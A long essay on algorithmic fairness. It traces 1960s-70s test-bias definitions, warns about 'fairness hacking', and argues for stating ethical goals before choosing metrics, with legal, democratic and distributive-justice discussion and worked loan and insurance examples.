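American psychologists debated most of these questions half a century ago. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which barred discrimination by employers and by universities that received federal money. Critics soon asked whether the tests used for hiring and admissions were discriminatory, and researchers responded with formulas for judging whether a test was fair.

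Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed one of the first formal definitions of test bias in 1966. By her definition, a test is biased against a group if predictions from a single line fitted to everyone are consistently too low for that group's members. Cleary compared SAT scores with later grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, so by this definition the errors favoured them.

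Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still leave a group with far fewer places than its number of capable members would justify. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. This means that (TP + FP)/(TP + FN) must be equal across groups, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the metric that Hardt and colleagues reintroduced in 2016 as equal opportunity. Also in 1973, Robert Linn described, but did not advocate, the criterion that Northpointe later used to defend COMPAS.

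Richard Darlington had meanwhile put several of the rival definitions into one notation. Let ρ(A,R) be the correlation between group membership and test score, ρ(A,Y) the correlation between group membership and later performance, and ρ(R,Y) the correlation between test score and later performance. The definitions then differ in how strongly they allow test scores to depend on the group:

- Cleary: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y)
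- Thorndike: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y)
- A third definition, under which the group has no influence on scores beyond its link with performance: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y)
- A fourth, close to demographic parity: ρ(A,R) = 0

If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with performance, and the test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, the permitted correlations between group membership and test score are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same exceptions 45 years later for a different set of criteria. With a weak test, Cleary's condition may be impossible to meet because it can require a correlation greater than 1. Thorndike's value, 0.2, is the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.1, and Darlington warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

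His own proposal was to stop looking for a neutral formula and to write the value judgement into the selection rule. The decision-maker first says how much it values admitting members of a minority group. It expresses this as a number k, meaning that a minority applicant with a later performance of Y is as desirable as a majority applicant with Y + k. If C is 0 for minority applicants and 1 for majority applicants, the rule is to select the people with the highest predicted values of

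Y − kC

When k is zero, this is ordinary selection by predicted performance. Darlington called the result "cultural optimality" to distinguish it from a claim that the test was fair.

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole calculated how the competing rules would affect the same applicants. In one example, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants seek 100 places, and a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed if selected. Test scores and performance are measured in standard deviations, and each extra unit of test score adds half a unit to predicted performance. From this we can calculate the value of k that would reproduce each rule's cut-offs, and the last column adds these values to Cole's figures.

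| Rule | Minority cut-off | Majority cut-off | Minority selected | Majority selected | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0 |
| Thorndike | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% | about 0.34 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% | about 0.41 |
| Darlington, with k = 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |

In this pool, every rule is equivalent to giving some weight to minority membership. An employer who selects purely by predicted performance sets that weight at zero, which is also a decision about values. But in a pool where the test predicts performance differently in the two groups, the same formula corresponds to a different weight.

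Cole disliked the explicit weight, which favours one group by prior decision. Cole thought a college that concentrates on the social value of selection may overlook how many of the students it selects will fail. Equal opportunity is based on the claims of applicants who could succeed, and it makes the institution bear the consequences of a poor test. In another of Cole's examples, where the test predicts badly for the minority, selecting by predicted performance admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them would have succeeded. Switching from a rule that requires the same minimum chance of success from everyone to equal opportunity lowers the success rate of selected students from 81% to 75%, and a college can decide whether to accept that drop.

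By 1976 several participants had concluded that statistics could not choose between the definitions. Linn wrote that values were implicit in the models and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt did this by connecting the formulas to ethical theories, including individualism, which judges each person on their own merits, and proportional representation. They interpreted Thorndike's formula as a kind of group quota. They also criticised the causal assumption behind Darlington's third definition, that ability influences the test score. Researchers usually have only a stand-in for ability, such as grades four years later, which cannot have caused the score on an entrance test.

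Work on the formulas then largely stopped. Looking back in 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because no statistic had settled whether a test was fair and the profession's views often conflicted with the public's. Psychologists turned to the narrower task of checking whether people of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer individual test questions correctly. Test designers still do this.

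In those ten years, making the values explicit showed that Cleary and Thorndike disagreed about whom selection should serve, and it let a college see how many people it would admit under each answer. It did not produce agreement, and neither Congress nor the courts said clearly how to weigh group disadvantage against individual merit. But Cole was disappointed because the hope had been for a formula that would end the argument, and stating a goal cannot provide one.

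Outside the journals, the United States Employment Service began in 1981 to rank job applicants' test scores within their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. It works like the two cut-offs in the admissions example, and the agency introduced it without public debate. By the middle of the decade it was highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The agency had adopted a contested answer without first defending the goal behind it. An open defence might have won support for the practice or brought the ban sooner.

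### Why the order matters

Stating a goal separately from the method lets people say which of the two they object to. In a 2010 survey that Schwöbel and Remmers cite, 77% of Europeans agreed that more women were needed in management, but only 19% favoured imposing quotas by law. If a government announced only a quota, it could not distinguish the many people who shared its goal but disliked the method from the few who rejected the goal.

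Stating an ethical goal first also shows who is responsible for it. Metcalf (2019), in *Engineering for Fairness*, describes a team whose software suggests job candidates. For management posts, 70% of the candidates it suggests are men. That figure may be statistically accurate, since fewer women may have management credentials. The team could leave the results alone, match the suggestions to the gender balance of the population, or strongly favour women to make up for past exclusion. Metcalf argues that the organisation has to make this choice because the data can't settle it, and that the best available test of a technology is whether its makers have openly justified what they did. This seems too weak as a test of fairness, since a company can clearly explain an indefensible aim. But without that explanation, an engineer's default setting becomes company policy and nobody has to answer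 for it.

The most practical argument concerns cheating. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare the abuse of fairness metrics with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. In the first of two forms they describe, an analyst keeps the metric fixed and varies the groups. They simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm with no built-in bias. Some attributes still showed a sizeable disparity by chance, so a critic could report only those, and a vendor could report only attributes with disparities near zero.

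Statisticians can guard against this by demanding stronger evidence when an analyst makes many comparisons, but this remedy can also be abused. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on an American survey of medical spending to predict how much care patients would use, and checked its fairness on 134 attributes. For race, the equal opportunity gap was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for 134 comparisons, the interval included zero. A company that wanted to hide a racial disparity could therefore test dozens of irrelevant attributes alongside race and report that no gap was significant after correction. An auditor who had stated a goal about race from the start would make one comparison and have no reason to apply so large a correction.

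In the second form, the analyst keeps the group fixed and picks whichever metric gives the preferred result. On the same survey data, 4 of 12 metrics indicated bias against white patients and 8 indicated bias against black patients. In a simulation with a very large difference in accuracy between two groups, three metrics, including demographic parity, still showed no bias. No statistical correction helps, because each metric correctly measures something different. Meding and Hagendorff recommend that analysts justify their metric beforehand, ideally in a plan registered before they build the model. Reporting every metric is less satisfactory, since the results may contradict one another and readers would still need to know why some matter more.

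This evidence shows that fairness hacking is easy, but not how often it happens. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably its most famous case, though they add that they cannot say either side did it intentionally. Stating a goal protects against fairness hacking only if the goal is specific. A vendor committed to "equality" could defend any of the 12 metrics after seeing the results. A vendor committed to ensuring that sick patients of every race receive care would find it hard to justify reporting demographic parity alone.

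### What "first" has to mean

Pre-registration offers protection only if the plan is written before the results are in. Schwöbel and Remmers set a different requirement, that decision-makers should state goals "independently of formalisation". A goal can meet this requirement even if somebody thought of the formula first, as long as the reasons for the goal would persuade a person who had never seen the formula.

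A strict rule that the goal must be settled before the metric would also prevent useful learning. Darlington's k comes from asking decision-makers how much predictive accuracy they would give up for a more diverse intake, and many of them could not have named a figure before they were asked. Schwöbel and Remmers change their minds in the company boards example. They start with the goal of balanced representation, formalise it as demographic parity, and notice that a permanent quota would satisfy the metric without making more women qualified. They then give priority to improving women's ability to compete, a sensible revision that the strict rule would forbid.

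Their change of mind differs from fairness hacking because it came from working through a hypothetical policy, which taught them something about the goal. Their reason makes sense without knowing any particular company's figures. A vendor who switches goals after a bad audit may offer an equally good reason, but outsiders cannot tell whether that reason or the audit result caused the switch. The decision-maker therefore has to state the goal before seeing test results for their own system, though some formal work can come first. If they revise the goal later, a dated record of both versions and the reason would let others judge the change, and the published audit should keep the results under the old goal.

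## Objections to stating goals openly

A decision-maker that keeps a dated record of its goals will still face objections. The record may leave out much of what the algorithm does to people, and drafting it may end an agreement that depended on the goals being vague. The record may also help someone sue the decision-maker. Even a lawful, well-drafted goal does not settle what right the decision-maker has to impose it.

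### Effects that nobody intended

The philosopher Rune Nyrup (2022) calls a design decision value-laden if someone with the same evidence could reasonably have chosen differently and the choice affects things people care about. The designer does not have to be thinking about values. A programmer who picks a data set because it is the largest available has made a value-laden decision if different patients would have received medical help with another data set.

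Nyrup distinguishes two ways of being open about such decisions. Retrospective value transparency means disclosing the values that motivated or influenced the designers. Prospective value transparency means disclosing how the system may affect the things people value, and which values would justify relying on it. A team can provide the first without the second, because a sincere account of its motives gives a patient only an indirect clue about who will get treatment.

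Values enter machine learning in at least three places, and a stated goal helps to a different degree in each. One is problem formulation, turning a vague aim into a task that a computer can solve. An employer who wants "good" employees could train a model on managers' ratings of teamwork, which are unreliable and may reproduce the managers' prejudices, or on sales figures, which are easy to collect but cover only part of the job. Nyrup thinks retrospective transparency works fairly well here because designers can usually explain such choices when asked. A stated goal also works, because if the employer has written that it wants people who help their colleagues, anyone can see that sales figures do not measure this.

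Values also enter because some errors are worse than others, an issue philosophers call inductive risk. Every system makes mistakes, and design choices affect which ones it makes and who bears them. A goal can specify that overlooking a sick patient is worse than treating a healthy one, and designers can weight the errors accordingly. But this only works if the data record the right thing. Nyrup cites an American system that selected patients for extra care using past health spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than other equally ill patients, so the system underestimated their need.

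An ordinary audit could miss this problem. Suppose 100 black and 100 white patients are equally ill, but each black patient spends $7,000 a year on care and each white patient $10,000. The programme admits everyone with predicted spending above $8,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly admits all the white patients and none of the black patients, and an audit of its predictions finds no errors in either group. A stated goal of equal care for equal need would give the auditor a reason to collect separate data on illness. Those data would reveal the problem, which the stated goal alone would not.

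Stating goals helps least with specification gaming, in which a system finds a solution that meets the formal specification but not the designers' intention. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant lesions were more likely to have been photographed next to a ruler. Fairness metrics can allow the same problem, since careless selection in one group can satisfy demographic parity. Because designers do not foresee these solutions, they cannot reveal them by disclosing their motives. Nyrup argues that prospective transparency is also of limited help, because someone has to notice an effect before anyone can disclose it.

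The best reply is that a goal lets people recognise a surprise as a failure, even though they cannot use it to predict one. Relying on the ruler is a mistake only because the goal was to detect cancer. Besides reporting motives, the goals that Schwöbel and Remmers have in mind specify who should become better off, so other people can compare them with the results. The objection does refute the view that a statement at the start is enough. According to *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, researchers make normative choices and trade-offs throughout the machine-learning process, and no opening statement could anticipate them all.

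### Agreement that depends on vagueness

People who disagree about justice can sometimes agree on a metric, and asking them for a common goal might destroy that agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls such settlements incompletely theorized agreements and describes three forms. People may share a general principle, such as racial equality, but disagree about what it requires. They may share a more specific rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination by government, without agreeing on either the theory behind it or the cases it covers. Or they may agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it, while their deeper theories differ. For example, people may want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might yield a medicine.

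Sunstein is most interested in the third form, and his main example comes from criminal justice. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write sentencing guidelines. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed with one another about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to prevention. The commission gave up on a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

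Sunstein argues that such settlements let busy officials reach decisions and allow the law to change as people's views do. He adds that the losers, who "lose a decision, but not the world", can accept the result more easily because nobody has officially rejected their beliefs.

A fairness metric can work in the same way. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, American agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. An employer that hired 60% of the applicants from one group and 40% from another would fail this test, since the ratio is two-thirds. Some people support the test because a large gap may reveal hidden prejudice, and others because they want employers to remove needless barriers, whether intended or not. The two camps can apply the test together for years, but they disagree when an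 employer proves that it meant no harm, because that answers only the first camp's concern.

People can agree on a metric for different reasons as long as those reasons lead to the same decisions. The agreement becomes unstable when they have to extend the metric to a new case, decide how large a gap to tolerate or decide when to stop using it. Suppose two groups of legislators support a quota for women on company boards. The first wants to make up for women's lack of access to the jobs that lead to board seats, and the second thinks powerful bodies should resemble the population. If women gain equal access but still hold only a third of the seats, the first group will want to end the quota and the second will want to keep it.

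Sunstein's account also limits the objection. He grants that the Sentencing Commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past practice, and training a model on past decisions carries the same risk. He defends these agreements mainly for judges, who must decide many cases quickly and lack a democratic mandate. In democratic politics, he writes, there is no taboo on appealing to deep theories. Even judges, in his account, almost always give some reason for their decisions.

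Schwöbel and Remmers ask for little more than that. A goal such as giving women an equal chance to gain boardroom experience doesn't require anyone to choose between Kant and utilitarianism. A committee could publish the goal, record that its members support it for different reasons, and list the events that would reopen the question. In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, Berg (2019) defends a similar approach to political progress, in which theorists stop claiming to have a complete ideal and build on incompletely theorized agreements. Some coalitions share only the metric and would break up if they had to state even a limited goal like this. Leaving the goal unstated to keep their agreement may be reasonable for a single decision with modest stakes. But if a rule will affect thousands of people over many years, the disagreement will probably come out anyway when somebody appeals.

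### Legal risk in the United States and the European Union

An American employer that writes down a goal for a particular group may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Congress added them to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The same 1991 law banned adjusting test scores by race, known as race-norming, so employers had to avoid tests that needlessly screened out a group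 but could not fix the problem by changing the scores.

The rules against disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no black candidate would have been promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A written target for black promotions would have made the challengers' case even easier. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) explains that discrimination law mostly works through side constraints, not through a fairness function to be maximised. An employer cannot excuse disparate treatment of one applicant by pointing to a better overall balance.

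In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), this kind of liability violates the Constitution because it requires policies that rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The order itself openly states an ethical goal. Its text, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, bases the policy on a principle that "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". This is close to formal equality of opportunity, in which everyone faces the same criteria. Because the order states the principle openly, supporters of substantive equality of opportunity can see what they are disputing.

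Federal agencies went much further in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they based liability on effects alone and pushed employers towards race-based decisions. The four-fifths test had allowed people to leave this disagreement unresolved. Later that month, the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). The Education Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rule in July, and by August the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

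None of this repealed the law. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. The Supreme Court is due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect employment too. Rejected applicants can still sue employers who stop testing their hiring software for unintentional bias, but if employers test the software and then change it to help one group, members of another may claim disparate treatment. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates the decision to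 keep testing.

Lenders lost official support for group-based goals within a few years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits special purpose credit programs, which let a bank serve people its ordinary criteria would reject. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that federal guidance encouraged banks in 2022 to offer these programs to underserved communities, but that seven agencies rescinded it in August 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Act. Two civil rights and community development organisations challenged those changes in court in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

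EU law is more permissive of openly group-based goals, at least in employment. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give the under-represented sex specific advantages to make it easier to pursue an occupation, or to prevent or compensate for disadvantages in their careers. The EU's Court of Justice has limited such preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), decided before the treaty contained this provision, it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that left room to consider each male candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

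A 2022 directive applies this approach to the company boards in Schwöbel and Remmers's example. It set large listed companies a target of having the under-represented sex hold 40% of non-executive director positions, or 33% of all director positions, by June 2026. A company that misses the target must generally prefer the candidate of that sex when two candidates are equally qualified. Stating a goal can therefore offer legal protection in the EU, because a government that defends a preference must show which disadvantage it is meant to address. But Article 157(4) covers only sex and working life, so a bank, or an employer concerned about ethnicity, would have to rely on separate directives and national law.

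American decision-makers can reduce their legal risk by describing the barrier they want to remove. For example, an employer could write "We will drop requirements that do not predict performance," which applies to every applicant, instead of "We will raise the share of black employees to 20%," which invites a claim of disparate treatment. The first wording is honest only if the employer would drop such requirements no matter whom they kept out. Staying silent offers less protection than it seems to, because courts in disparate-treatment cases look for intent and the other side can usually obtain internal emails. Even so, some employers with lawful aims will decide they are better off writing nothing. The legal risk is a serious practical objection to stating group-based goals openly in the United States, though it does not show that the goals are wrong.

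### Who may set the goal

Stating a goal clearly does not give anyone the authority to pursue it. Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that algorithmic fairness is more a political question than a technical one. No tool can satisfy every reasonable metric, so each choice favours the interests of some people, such as judges or defendants, over others. Wong draws on the democratic principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. A company's ethicists may be better informed than its engineers, but they have no more right to choose the goal for everyone else.

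Decision-makers might answer that they follow discrimination law, which elected legislators wrote. Wong objects that algorithms can disadvantage people through patterns that match no attribute the law protects, and that legislation changes slowly. Another problem is that agencies can reverse their interpretation of a law without Congress changing its text, as US federal agencies have done with Title VII since 2025.

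Wong's solution adapts a framework called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care. Even rich countries cannot pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about which patients should come first. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what kind of process would give a patient good reason to accept a refusal as legitimate. They arrived at four conditions, which Wong applies to fairness metrics:

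- Publicity: decision-makers publish their choice and the reasons for it.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant when looking for terms they can all live with. Involving a broad range of affected people helps to test this.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and decision-makers can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Regulation: a public body makes sure that the other three conditions are met.

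Wong strengthens the publicity condition by requiring decision-makers to explain in plain language who is likely to gain or lose. If a company doesn't, its choice of metric is illegitimate. Wong credits Northpointe with meeting the original condition when it explained its criterion in response to ProPublica. That seems generous, since courts were already using the scores.

Relevance is the most disputed condition, partly because Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded". Wong favours a replacement from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers must look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, this means choosing the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Suppose a tax office has to choose between two rules for selecting audits, with these invented effects on honest taxpayers:

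| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest recent immigrants audited | 60 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Other honest taxpayers audited | 180 of 9,000 | 360 of 9,000 |
| Total | 240 | 400 |

An official who wants the fewest mistaken audits would choose rule A. Badano's condition seems to favour rule B, because it lowers the greatest risk any honest person faces from 6% to 4%, and a lower total of mistaken audits is an impersonal reason that cannot override individual claims. But an honest taxpayer whom only rule B selects could reply that an audit is just as unpleasant for someone outside the immigrant group. The tax office still has to decide whether people's claims concern the risk of an audit or the audit itself. Wong accepts that the condition does not decide between competing claims and values it for limiting the kinds of reasons that count.

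Wong also considers voting insufficient. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked crowdsourced participants to vote on which features an algorithm could fairly use, then designed the algorithm around the results. Wong objects that such a vote adds up preferences without requiring anyone to give reasons or respond to them. But deliberation also has drawbacks, some of which Wong acknowledges. It can exclude people who do not express themselves in formal arguments, and the search for consensus can suppress real differences. The framework also does not specify exactly whom to include, and studies of affected people can only partly fill that gap.

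Other critics doubt that publicity and participation are enough while power is unequal. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that transparency can leave citizens dependent on the experts and officials who explain the system to them. *To Democratize Algorithms* goes further, arguing that oppressed groups need the power to resist harmful technologies, which requires distributing power more equally in democratic institutions and society. A public consultation that cannot stop a project would not give them that power.

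These arguments count against treating a published goal as final, but they also support publishing one, because people cannot appeal against reasons they have never seen. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that decision-makers owe decision subjects a justification based on principles drawn from the democratic ideal of public reason. A decision-maker could therefore publish its goal as a proposal, with a date for review and a way for affected people to have it changed. How much say they should have depends partly on the stakes and on whether they can go elsewhere. Defendants should have more say than members of a shop's loyalty scheme, for example, because they cannot switch courts as a customer can switch shops. Wong's fourth condition also needs a regulator willing to enforce the other three, and in 2026 several of the American agencies best placed to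 do so were withdrawing from disparate-impact cases.

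## Translating an ethical goal into a formula

After a bank publishes its goal, an analyst still has to turn it into a formula. If the goal is to help families build lasting credit, the analyst must decide whether to count the loans the bank approves or the loans those families repay. The two counts lead to different formulas, and the bank can choose a poor one even when nobody disputes its goal.

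### From concept to metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, divide this work into two steps. They distinguish a concept, which is a broad idea such as fairness, from a conception, which is a particular account of what that idea requires. The decision-maker first chooses a conception that suits the setting, then breaks it into things an analyst can measure, gives each a weight and defends the weights.

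To justify the first choice, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp ask what the concept is for. This approach comes from conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy in which philosophers evaluate concepts and try to improve them. A concept's normative function is the reason it is worth having, and this may differ from how people currently use the concept. For example, officials might punish marginalised groups disproportionately in the name of justice, but that is no reason to define justice to fit the practice. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the main function of fairness is to guide how people treat one another, and so to promote social harmony and trust. The best conception of fairness is the one that serves this function in a given setting.

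One of their examples, which draws on work by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, is insurance. Insurance is a form of solidarity because it spreads costs over a group, but there are two conceptions of what the members share. Under risk solidarity, they share the cost of everyone's risks, however unequal. Under chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of young and older drivers, and that young drivers cost it $600 a year on average and older drivers $400. If we ignore the insurer's own expenses, everyone pays $500 under risk solidarity. Under chance solidarity, young drivers pay $600 and older drivers pay $400. Health insurance often follows the first conception and car insurance the second.

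Chance solidarity leads fairly directly to a metric, which requires that people who pay the same premium have the same average claims, whichever group they belong to. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) tests this metric on a data set of 678,013 French motor policies. A pricing model that left out the car's age systematically disadvantaged people whose cars were less than ten years old. Adding the car's age removed this systematic disadvantage and made the predictions slightly more accurate, though the same fix might not work on other data.

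The function of insurance did not determine which of the two conceptions to adopt, because both are forms of solidarity. A society that charges sick and healthy people the same for health cover has also made a moral judgement about who should pay for illness. Social harmony is an even weaker guide, since an arrangement can please a majority while leaving a minority badly off. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp could answer that harmony of this sort does not count, but then they need a view of justice before they can apply the function. They accept that choosing between conceptions will remain difficult and advise assessors to state which one they adopted and why.

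### A template for distributing benefits

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a more detailed method for goals about who gets what. The decision-maker has to answer four questions:

- How much does each possible result benefit or harm the person concerned?
- Which groups should the comparison cover? Membership of these groups should plausibly be a cause of the inequality.
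- Which feature, if any, gives people different claims to the benefit? It might be need, merit or the ability to repay a loan.
- What pattern should the benefits follow across the groups?

The first answer takes the form of four numbers. As before, Ŷ is 1 if the bank approves an applicant, and Y is 1 if the applicant would repay. Each number w has two subscripts, the decision and then the outcome, so w₁₀ is the value to an applicant of getting a loan and defaulting on it. The applicant's benefit is

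U = w₁₁ŶY + w₁₀Ŷ(1 − Y) + w₀₁(1 − Ŷ)Y + w₀₀(1 − Ŷ)(1 − Y)

For any one applicant, three of the four terms are zero, which leaves the value of what actually happened. Let J be the feature that gives people different claims, and j the value of it that matters. If the chosen pattern is equality, the average benefit E must be the same in both groups among people with equal claims:

E(U | J = j, A = 1) = E(U | J = j, A = 2)

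Several standard metrics follow from this formula. For demographic parity, assume that all applicants have the same claim, so that J drops out. Assume also that approval is worth w₁ to everyone, whether or not they repay, and that refusal is worth w₀. The average benefit in group a is then

E(U | A = a) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

If w₁ and w₀ differ from each other but each has the same value in every group, the groups' average benefits are equal exactly when their approval rates are equal.

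For equal opportunity, assume that only people who would repay have a claim. J is now Y, the terms containing 1 − Y disappear, and the average becomes

E(U | Y = 1, A = a) = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

For equal predictive value, compare only the people whom the bank approved. J is now Ŷ, and

E(U | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) × P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a)

The derivations show what somebody would have to believe for each metric to measure a fair distribution of benefits.

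| Metric | Assumption about benefit | Who has a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A loan is worth as much to someone who defaults as to someone who repays | Every applicant |
| Equal opportunity | A loan is worth the same to every good borrower, and harm to people who default does not count | People who would repay |
| Equal predictive value | A loan is worth a different amount to someone who repays than to someone who defaults | People the bank approves |

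All three cases also assume that a given result is worth the same in both groups and that fairness means equality. Many people would reject some of these assumptions. The assumption behind demographic parity is implausible in lending because a default can damage a borrower's finances for years. Equal predictive value is also odd in lending, since the loan is the benefit the bank is distributing, and it is hard to see why only people who already have one should have a claim. The metric makes more sense in insurance, where paying a premium gives people a claim on the common fund.

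But someone can use a metric without holding the beliefs in the table. A bank may want equal approval rates only because it distrusts its repayment records for one group. The template is most useful for a decision-maker who wants to distribute benefits fairly and has to say what the benefits are.

Baumann and colleagues formalise three alternatives to equality as answers to the fourth question. Maximin selects the rule under which the worst-off group does as well as possible. Priority maximises the sum of the groups' average benefits after multiplying the worst-off group's benefit by a number k greater than 1. Sufficiency requires every group to reach a minimum level t and permits inequality above it.

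### A loan example

These patterns can recommend different rules for the same applicants. In this invented example, a bank must use a single cut-off for two groups of 100 people each. A borrower who repays gains $1,000 from the loan, one who defaults loses $3,000, and an applicant who is refused gains and loses nothing. In group 1, 20 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 50 have an 80% chance and 30 have a 60% chance. In group 2, the corresponding numbers are 20, 20 and 60.

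Lending to someone with a 90% chance of repaying gives that person an expected benefit of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $3,000, or $600. The same calculation gives an expected benefit of $200 for someone with an 80% chance and an expected loss of $600 for someone with a 60% chance. The bank has four options.

| Minimum chance of repaying | Approved, group 1 and group 2 | Average benefit, group 1 | Average benefit, group 2 |
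|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to nobody | 0% and 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | 20% and 20% | $120 | $120 |
| 80% | 70% and 40% | $220 | $160 |
| 60% (lend to everyone) | 100% and 100% | $40 | −$200 |

Under equality, the bank can lend to nobody or use the 90% cut-off, and a sensible bank would use the cut-off. Maximin selects the 80% cut-off because group 2 gets $160 instead of $120, and priority selects it too for any k above 1. Under sufficiency, a minimum of $100 permits both the 90% and 80% cut-offs, while a minimum of $150 permits only the 80% cut-off. Demographic parity holds under three of the four options, but not under the one that is best for both groups.

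An egalitarian could still object to the 80% cut-off. If both groups are bidding for the same houses, a group that gains $160 while its rivals gain $220 may be worse off than before. In that case, the table omits part of how the loans affect people, and the bank should revise the benefits before choosing a pattern. If relative position does not matter here, it is hard to defend taking $40 from the average member of group 2 to close the gap.

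### Rawls and false positives

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to choose a fairness metric for lending, following an argument Buijsman published in 2023. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities must be attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

Buijsman infers from the second condition that a bank should pick the metric that most closely tracks the finances of the worst-off group. Loans that end in default (false positives) are by far the most costly result for applicants, so the bank should equalise false positive rates across groups and keep them low. In medicine, the same reasoning might favour focusing on false negatives, because a missed diagnosis can deprive a patient of treatment. In hiring, fair equality of opportunity takes precedence,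 and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend a causal metric because a candidate's social background should not affect their chance of getting a job.

As evidence for the lending case, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite a 2018 model by Lydia Liu and colleagues, in which demographic parity can harm a disadvantaged group by giving its members loans they cannot repay. They also say that the disparity in defaults does not occur if the bank equalises false positive rates, but Liu and colleagues did not test that metric. They compared demographic parity with equal true positive rates, known as equal opportunity. The model therefore supports the warning about demographic parity but provides no direct evidence for the recommended alternative.

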